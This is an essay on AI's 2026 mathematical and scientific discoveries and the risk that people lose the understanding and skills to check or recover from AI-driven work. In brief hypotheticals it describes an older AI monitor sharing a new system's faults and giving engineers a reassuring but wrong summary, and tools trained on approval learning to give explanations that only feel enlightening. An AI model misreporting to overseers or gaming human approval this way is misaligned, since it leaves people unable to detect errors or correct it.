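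By the end of 2026, AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős (Fortune, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. A week earlier, forecasters had not expected a proof until 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

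The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's developers and users certified it the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate set of checks on all 175,187 files, which found no errors. To guard against bugs in Lean itself, everything the main theorems depend on was also run through a second, independently written checking program, and it passed. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

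Two more results appeared on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture, open since the late 1970s, is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers with almost the same formula. A computer can find the determinant quickly, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

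The other result was a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects a whole network, such as cables joining a group of towns. Computer scientists had looked for decades for a method that makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that they described its main ideas as "entirely generated by AI". Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

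These results show that AI can make major discoveries, and they are not just a few lucky successes that companies chose to announce. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes a controlled test of four AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. For seven of the problems, experts judged that at least one system had produced a solution that needed minor revisions at most. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

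People still contributed to some of the discoveries. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, though *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Other results needed much less help. OpenAI obtained most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt each, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

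A weaker version of premise 3 is that AI can make discoveries only by drawing on theories that people understood first. Tao points out that AI learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries simplifying and organising. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If AI can combine human theories but not create equally useful ones, discoveries might become rarer once it has exploited the existing theories. Nobody knows whether AI has this limitation. Even if it does, there are a great many theories to draw on, and the slowdown would come after a period of extraordinary progress.

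### Whether anyone understands the proofs

Tao divides the solution of a mathematical problem into five stages. Someone finds a proof, checks it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians absorb it into their own work, and eventually textbooks adopt a standard proof, which is often better than the original. AI has sped up finding and checking proofs much more than the other stages. Tao therefore expects "proof indigestion", in which correct proofs pile up faster than people can learn from them.

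The Riemann proof is an extreme case because Alpöge released only the Lean code. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof's length at about 60,000 pages. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent user of Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson expects that it will take years to extract the main ideas.

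Rubinstein has started to write a guide for human readers, with help from several AI models. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen statements in ordinary mathematical language but does not fully prove any of them. Readers can therefore see roughly how the argument fits together but not yet why its main parts are true.

It was very early to expect more only two days after the proof appeared, and AI is helping people catch up. Sernau and colleagues shortened the Lean code by a factor of more than 200 within five days of its release. At 50 lines a page, their version would fill about 1,500 pages, which a determined group could at least read. Shorter code isn't necessarily clearer, and they also posted a longer, more readable version of about 300,000 lines.

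Mathematicians understand some of the other results better. Khanna, Putterman and Song presumably understand their algorithm well, since they simplified it. It is less clear how well people understand the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year", but an expert can judge a theorem's importance without following its proof.

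A written proof doesn't always help readers understand the proof that a computer has checked. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof, which the computer checked, did not correspond to the written proof published with it. Someone who studied the written proof could easily believe, mistakenly, that they understood why the computer had accepted the theorem. This is very close to the illusion of explanatory depth that Messeri and Crockett describe.

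Polished writing can also make a proof harder to learn from. Tao recalls struggling with a paper by Jean Bourgain as a young mathematician, and learning how Bourgain thought by working through it. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they had difficulty, such as an unusually careful step or an apology, so readers know where to slow down. AI often makes the hard and easy steps look equally smooth. This is probably easier to fix than most problems in this section, because developers could train AI to point out the difficult steps.

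So far, mathematicians have not abandoned the Riemann hypothesis the way they abandoned foliations. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof. But the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous problem in mathematics, and less famous results attract much less attention. Tao says that a website of Erdős problems already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check. Aaronson admitted that he had almost forgotten one AI-assisted result on quantum computing days after it appeared, although it would have been among the best results of 2025.

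Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about what an unexplained proof is worth. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should contain ideas people can grasp and share, and that AI has not supplied what mathematicians most wanted. "Empty" seems too strong, because mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis was true, and they can now rely on those theorems. Thurston, who cared a great deal about understanding, also observed that people sometimes want a theorem only to use it.

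Tao suggests that mathematicians should not publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof. This would slow publication and give people a reason to understand what AI produces. It might also delay useful results, though authors could post the Lean code in the meantime. More broadly, Tao proposes that mathematicians give less credit for proving a theorem first and more for explaining it. That would address the problem Thurston described, because a person could still make a career in a field where AI had proved all the main theorems.

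### Experiments that take time

A computer checked the Riemann proof within a day, but no computer can check a new drug that quickly. In most sciences, AI's effect on the pace of discovery depends on both how fast AI can produce ideas and how fast people can test them.

A survey of 637 American and British scientists suggests that testing is already falling behind in many laboratories. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech report that the scientists estimated AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

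A growing backlog of untested hypotheses doesn't mean that discovery has slowed. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test 8, and with AI it thinks of 30 and tests 12. Its backlog grows nine times as fast as before, but it also tests 50% more hypotheses. The survey is good evidence that testing limits the benefits of AI for many scientists, but it doesn't show that those scientists are making fewer discoveries.

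The limit can still be severe. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of trials in patients. If AI did all the other work instantly, the drug would still take six years. Development would be about 1.7 times as fast, far short of the tenfold acceleration Amodei forecasts for biology and medicine.

AI could get around part of this limit by choosing better drugs to test. If one in ten drugs succeeds in trials and AI raises this to two in ten, the same trials produce twice as many useful drugs. The gain in this example cannot exceed tenfold, because at that point every drug succeeds. The model of Agrawal and colleagues includes this effect. It multiplies the productivity of the four stages of research, so improving one stage raises total output even if the others stay the same.

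Some evidence suggests AI is becoming good at such choices. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments and drew conclusions in eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

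This is impressive because deciding what to try next is a large part of what people mean by scientific judgment. But the experiments ran on computers, where a researcher can get an answer quickly and repeat the test under almost identical conditions. An AI system that chose experiments on mice would have far fewer results to learn from, and accidents such as contaminated samples would affect many of them. *TasteVal* is therefore better evidence about AI research than about biology.

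The result is directly relevant to the model of Agrawal and colleagues, who assume that people will keep some advantage in judgment. In the 2026 version of their paper, they treat human judgment as indispensable for tasks such as guessing the cause of a surprising result or weighing competing aims, particularly where data are scarce. They distinguish ordinary scientists from experts in using AI. In their model, better AI raises productivity more than proportionally, and the gain is larger when more scientists are AI experts. A government that followed the model would therefore pay for better AI and also train scientists to use it.

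The model assumes that people will remain necessary, so it can't show that they will. In the 2025 draft, Agrawal and colleagues say they do not rule out AI eventually matching human judgment, but expect this to remain hard for AI over roughly the next decade. If *TasteVal*'s results extended to other sciences, the assumption would fail sooner than they expected, and the case for human judgment would have to rest on something other than productivity.

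Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ partly because some leave out science. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 forecast by Acemoglu that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu left out revolutionary changes to the process of science because large-scale advances of that kind seemed unlikely within the decade. The discoveries of 2026 make this much harder to assume. They don't yet show that the economic forecast was too low, since a proof about prime numbers does little to raise factory output.

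Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent position depends less on the limitations of current AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how fast AI's effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. A hospital with an excellent AI-designed treatment, for example, might still need to train its staff and persuade regulators that the treatment is safe.

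They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The speed of progress in mathematics fits this view. *TasteVal* is a partial counterexample, because its research tasks were open-ended, though they still gave quick feedback. Byrnes's objection is much weaker against this position than against the 2025 essay, since better AI would not by itself shorten clinical trials or speed up regulators.

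### Discovery without understanding

The discoveries of 2026 did not refute two claims. One is that slow experiments and institutions may limit what AI can achieve in some fields. This is essentially the weakest of the pessimists' claims, that AI will advance science less than promised. Such a shortfall would disappoint patients waiting for a cure, but it is no reason to think that science would do worse than it did without AI.

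The other is that humanity may lose its understanding of the world while discovery speeds up. Under stagnation, a patient dies because nobody has found a cure, whereas here AI has found the cure but no doctor can explain why it works or tell whether it suits a patient who differs from those in the trial. Improving AI is a natural remedy for stagnation, but it could make the loss of understanding worse by giving people even less reason to learn. The usual measures of scientific progress would not reveal the problem, since patents, cures and proofs could all be increasing.

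People have always used things they did not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone discovered how it reduces pain, and patients were much better off for it. Doctors could still observe whether it worked, and scientists could investigate why. Losing human understanding becomes much more serious if people can no longer do either and have to ask AI whether its own discoveries are correct.

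The Riemann proof has not put mathematicians in that position, because they understand what the theorem states and how Lean checks a proof, even though they cannot yet explain why the theorem is true. The danger is greater in medicine, where one AI system might design a drug, run the trial and interpret the results. If the people who could repeat the trial had retired without successors, a serious error might go unnoticed until it had harmed many patients. Even if the system made no errors, people would depend on it to know what their medicines do, which would make it harder for them to control institutions that AI runs.

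## Whether the damage would be permanent

This kind of dependence on AI would be harmful, but a society might recover from it. Premise 4 is that institutions will not correct the trend in time, and premise 5 is that the loss will be severe and lasting enough to be a catastrophe. Weaker epistemic capacity could lead to catastrophe in three main ways.

One way the damage could be permanent is through lasting stagnation, in which people lose the ability to make discoveries, AI does not make up for it, and progress stops. Civilisation then either never achieves most of what it could have, or lives with dangerous technologies for so long that one of them destroys it.

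Even if people's judgement worsened for only a few decades, the damage could be permanent if they mishandled another danger during that time. For example, someone might release an engineered virus, or a company might build a dangerous AI system. If people misread the evidence and acted too late, the harm could be irreversible, even though their judgement might later have recovered.

People could also become irreversibly dependent on AI, even if science is thriving. They might hand over more of their thinking, stop training successors and rebuild their institutions around machines. If they later wanted to take the work back, nobody would be able to do it. Or they might never want to, because nobody could tell that anything was wrong.

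### Stagnation and the time of perils

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill makes the best-known case for fearing stagnation. Humanity has, or will soon have, technologies that could end civilisation, such as engineered viruses, but it does not yet have good defences against them. If progress stopped at this point, humanity would risk disaster every year. A civilisation stuck with 1920s technology would have had a similar problem, because it would eventually have run out of fossil fuels.

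A 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year would add up to a risk of about 9.5% over 100 years, because the chance of getting through all 100 years is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. The table shows how the cumulative risk changes with the yearly figure.

| Length of stagnation | 0.001% a year | 0.01% a year | 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 300 years | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% |
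| 1,000 years | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Nobody knows which column is right. Ord's estimate for nuclear war, about one in 1,000 per century, belongs in the first column. The case for the last column depends mostly on technologies that are only now arriving.

MacAskill put the chance of stagnation this century at 35% and thought it might last a very long time. Even someone who is 90% sure it would last only a couple of centuries, but gives a 10% chance to ten thousand years, should expect it to last about 1,180 years on average. That average overstates the danger. If the risk of civilisation being destroyed were 0.1% a year, 1,180 years of stagnation would carry a 69% risk, but the split in MacAskill's example would carry only about 26%, because most of the average comes from the unlikely ten-thousand-year case and a civilisation can only be destroyed once.

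Soon after the book appeared, five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of stagnation this century at 5%. AI's discoveries since then favour the lower figure. Stagnation now seems possible only if AI runs out of human theories to build on, or if people somehow lose access to AI after forgetting how to manage without it.

### Dangers that come from new technology

Economic research suggests that stagnation would make people less safe in the long run, even though slower science would also delay dangerous inventions. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth raises the risk of catastrophe at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner developed this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) by separating two sources of risk.

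State risk comes from having a technology, as with nuclear weapons in their silos. Faster progress reduces it by shortening the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. Richer societies are also willing to pay more for safety, since they have more to lose and extra spending money matters less to them. In one illustration, where the risk is currently 0.1% a year, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival from 65% to about 65.7%. By the same arithmetic, and ignoring any change in policy, a century's halt at that level of risk would cut the chance from 65% to about 59%, and a permanent halt would cut it to zero.

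Transition risk comes from introducing a technology, as when a laboratory first creates a new pathogen. In a discussion of the original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader objected that if growth stopped, the yearly risk should fall almost to nothing because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if all the risk comes from new technology, complete stagnation is the safest path.

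But merely slowing down may not help. Suppose 20 dangerous inventions lie ahead, each with a 1% chance of ending civilisation when people first try it. The total risk is 18% whether people make them over 50 years or 500. Stopping for good after five would limit the risk from inventions to 5%, but civilisation would have to live with the existing inventions forever. Stopping for 300 years and then starting again would be the worst choice, because people would still face all 20 inventions and would spend three extra centuries exposed to the old dangers.

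*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) attempts to measure this trade-off for biology. It weighs the higher incomes and longer lives that science brings against the danger that faster science will let terrorists design deadly viruses sooner. The benefits are much larger unless science might end civilisation. Specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times higher than those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. In one version of the model, speeding up science is a mistake if the specialists are right and the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but anyone who sides with the specialists would have some reason to welcome slower biology.

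None of this fits a loss of epistemic capacity very well, because the models mostly cover science speeding up or slowing down as a whole. AI seems likely to change the balance between fields. It advances fastest where it can check its answers quickly, which may include designing molecules, and more slowly where people need years of evidence and good judgement, as in regulating laboratories or preparing for epidemics. If people also lost their ability to do this slower work, civilisation would face new dangers without the matching protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that their result does not cover such uneven changes.

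Trammell and Aschenbrenner's more hopeful results also assume that governments respond sensibly to risk. A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quoted Carl Shulman's objection that the original paper treats safety policy as if the whole world made one rational decision about it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. A society that had forgotten how to judge evidence would be prone to such a failure, however rich it was.

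### A bad decade at the wrong time

A period of poor judgement can do permanent damage even if judgement later recovers. Suppose a civilisation has to make ten momentous decisions in a century, each with a 1% chance of an irreparable mistake. The total risk is about 10%. If poor judgement doubles the chance of a mistake in all ten decisions, the total rises to 18%. If it affects only three of them, which might all fall within a few years, the total is still 12%.

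Many of the decisions may concern AI. *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, mentions how to manage AI systems with harmful aims, whether to give AI systems rights, and how to divide the resources of space. Each of these decisions could be hard to undo. For example, people might hand the future to machines that feel nothing because they wrongly concluded that the machines were conscious, or mistreat an enormous number of conscious machines because they wrongly concluded that they were not.

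Suppose a company has to decide whether its newest AI system is safe enough to run a country's power grid. Its engineers used to read each new system's records themselves and look for odd behaviour, but now an older AI system does this and writes a summary. If the older system shares the new one's faults, the summary may be reassuring but wrong, and the engineers are too out of practice to notice. The company might not discover its mistake until the new system controlled the grid.

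This route requires much less than the others, and it remains possible even if AI keeps making discoveries. But it applies only if better judgement would have prevented the disaster, and experts are often right but ignored. In Patel's interview *Will MacAskill*, MacAskill recalls that people on Facebook were taking the coronavirus seriously in January 2020 while official institutions were failing to respond to new evidence. Those institutions had plenty of scientists, so preserving human expertise would remove only part of the risk.

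### How people lose skills and regain them

Whether people could stop relying on AI depends partly on how hard it is to recover a lost skill. The most famous case of lost skills comes from Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Over the following millennia, Aboriginal Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and largely gave up eating fish. When Europeans arrived, they had a simpler set of tools than people on the mainland.

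In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that Tasmania's population, roughly 4,000 people, had been too small to keep the more difficult skills alive. In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most do worse, but a few do better through luck or experiment. With N learners, average skill changes each generation by

β(ln N + 0.577) − α

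Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and β is how much the copies vary. A larger population is more likely to contain an exceptionally good copy, which the next generation can learn from. If α is eight times β, the skill improves with more than about 1,670 learners. For a harder skill, with α nine times β, the threshold is about 4,550. A population of 4,000 learners would get better at the first skill and gradually lose the second.

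Other researchers dispute this explanation. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the way they lived, and some archaeologists think they gave up fish because seals and shellfish were better food. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that population size does not explain the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools, and questioned whether people in such societies learn from the most skilled person available. Henrich and others defended the theory. In a study of ten Pacific island societies, larger populations tended to have more kinds of fishing tools, which supports the theory. If the critics are right, the Tasmanians dropped skills they no longer needed, much as most people have stopped doing long division.

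Even if Henrich is right, the comparison with the modern world is loose. The Tasmanians had no writing, and the sea kept them from relearning skills from their neighbours. A modern country has libraries, instructional videos and AI tutors. But a highly specialised field may have only a few hundred experts, far fewer than the population of Tasmania. And if every country lets AI take over the same field, there will be no country where people still practise it.

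Libraries also lack a lot of what experts know. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a study of nuclear weapons based on interviews with their designers, who relied heavily on tacit knowledge acquired over years of design work and testing, such as a feel for how a real bomb would differ from a computer's prediction. Written plans were a poor substitute. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and British scientists had worked on the original project, yet both countries took longer to build their first bomb than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, people could in a sense "uninvent" them, so that anyone who wanted them later would have to do much of the inventing again.

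American engineers once had to recover lost knowledge on a small scale. They stopped making a warhead material known as Fogbank around 1990, and when they tried to make it again in the 2000s, the new batches did not come out right. They eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity, which modern methods removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they never wrote it down. Recovery took several years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

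These cases suggest that a rich society can usually recover a lost technique if it wants to badly enough. But the engineers knew the new Fogbank was wrong because they could test it against a clear standard. Someone who depends on AI to set the standard and run the test might not know there is something to recover.

AI could preserve some tacit knowledge by recording how experts work and teaching it to beginners. This would be a good safeguard if people had merely lost interest in a skill, but it would help much less if they needed the skill because the AI had become unreliable or dangerous. Preserving knowledge this way could also be dangerous in fields where ignorance keeps people safe. Clancy cites research finding that the difficulty of laboratory work was the main obstacle for terrorists who wanted biological weapons, and AI may make that work easier.

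### Reasons to expect recovery

Visible harm usually leads to a response. If several bridges designed by AI collapsed, governments would start hiring engineers within weeks. Premise 4 is much more plausible for harm that stays hidden, such as the retirement of specialists in a disease that has not yet appeared.

Recovery also doesn't require everyone to change course at once. In the interview with Patel, MacAskill argues that technological progress is very hard to stop for good, because if thousands of societies stagnate and only one keeps growing, that one eventually becomes almost the whole world economy. This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation, although *What We Owe the Future* gives reasons why recovery might take a long time, including the spread of a single global culture and falling populations.

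MacAskill's argument gives much less reason to expect recovery from dependence on AI, and may even count against it. A country that keeps humans in charge of its laboratories and ministries would probably grow more slowly than one that lets AI run them, so by his reasoning the dependent countries would come to dominate the world economy. The independent country could still be valuable as a place where people remember how to do things without AI, as long as the others did not absorb or outcompete it first.

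Patel also cites the quick recoveries of Europe after the Black Death and of Hiroshima after the atomic bomb. These show how resilient societies can be, but the survivors still had most of the knowledge they needed, and Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan. A society that lost its knowledge would still have its buildings but would no longer have people who knew how to repair them.

Poor judgement may sometimes prevent its own correction. Finnveden worries in *Project ideas* that if people's sources of information and habits of thought get bad enough, they may no longer have the judgement to switch to better ones. This differs from the zero-knowledge trap of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which people stop learning because it is no longer worth the effort. In Finnveden's scenario, people might be eager to learn but trust the wrong sources.

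### AI that helps people think

AI tools could also make people's judgement better than it has ever been. Forethought imagines browsers that flag misleading claims and manipulative language, and show where a claim came from and how often its author has been right. Officials could get excellent forecasts on demand, and everyone could have a personal tutor. If lying became harder than finding out the truth, people would have a much better chance of handling AI and other dangers well.

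Forethought thinks that an early improvement or decline in a society's thinking may reinforce itself. People with good tools are better at recognising and building more of them, while people with bad tools may not notice the problem. In the past, decline was limited because spreading falsehoods took a lot of work by willing helpers, and because people who noticed they were being deceived found new ways to check what they were told. AI can do the helpers' work, and it may change the flow of information faster than people can adapt. Forethought therefore considers both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes quite likely, though it offers historical examples, such as the Enlightenment and closed religious groups, rather than an estimate.

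Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens when AI does most of the work of building such tools. Anyone with enough computing power could then build a powerful one quickly. The hard part would be making sure that a tool is accurate and that people trust the right ones.

Forethought's two main worries are what it calls epistemic misalignment and trust lock-in. Epistemic misalignment occurs when a tool misleads people in a way they can't detect. For example, a tool trained to give explanations that people find enlightening might learn to give ones that merely feel enlightening. Trust lock-in occurs when an early, mediocre tool becomes so widely trusted that better ones can't replace it, particularly if people ask the tool itself which one to use. Forethought also worries that people with the best tools could use them to gain money and power and so stay ahead, and that users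 could lose the ability to reason without help.

Proposed remedies include tools that outsiders can inspect, developers who don't profit from misleading people, and collections of good human judgements for training and testing later systems. The collections will be harder to make after the people with good judgement retire, which is a reason to start on them soon.

The tools will probably work best where they can learn from clear feedback. People can check a forecasting system's predictions within months, so they can tell whether to trust it. It is harder to check whether a machine is conscious or whether a constitution will serve people well in 200 years. Yet permanent mistakes are most likely in decisions about questions like these, since people can correct other mistakes when they see the results. Forethought's case is therefore a good reason to expect fewer ordinary errors, but a weaker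 reason to expect fewer irreversible ones.

### Whether people would fight back

Some critics think accounts of slow decline leave out politics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička says people in their scenarios look on as machines take over their decisions, whereas in reality people form opinions about new technology, organise, and fight over it.

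The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more such resistance, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals who are good at organising. People also tend to resist when they feel they are losing their freedom to choose. The European Union might also restrict AI in ways that the United States does not. If one region kept more decisions in human hands, the loss of human control would not be global.

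Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how people develop or use it. This could happen before the technology arrives, so a widely believed prediction of human disempowerment might help prevent that disempowerment.

The criticism is partly right, because anyone who predicts that nobody will successfully resist over the next 50 years needs to explain why. But Kulveit and colleagues do offer an explanation, so the real disagreement is about whether resistance would succeed. They argue that voters who act may find that fixing one institution strains another, and that AI could help a government contain a revolt.

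The best reply to Jedlička's argument uses several points he concedes. The Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. A failed revolt can strengthen those in power for decades. Some harms become obvious only after a society relies on their cause, as with fossil fuels and climate change. Historians mostly study societies that managed to correct themselves, so correction may look easier in hindsight than it is. None of those societies faced machines more intelligent than its people. Kulveit and colleagues would add that strikes work because employers need workers, and AI could end that need.

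People get angry about losing a job or a vote, but few will protest because doctors no longer understand the drugs they prescribe, especially if the drugs work. Resistance may therefore protect human knowledge mainly as a side effect. If radiologists won a rule requiring a person to read a tenth of all scans, they would probably have fought for it to protect their salaries, but the hospital would still have someone who could tell when the machine was wrong.
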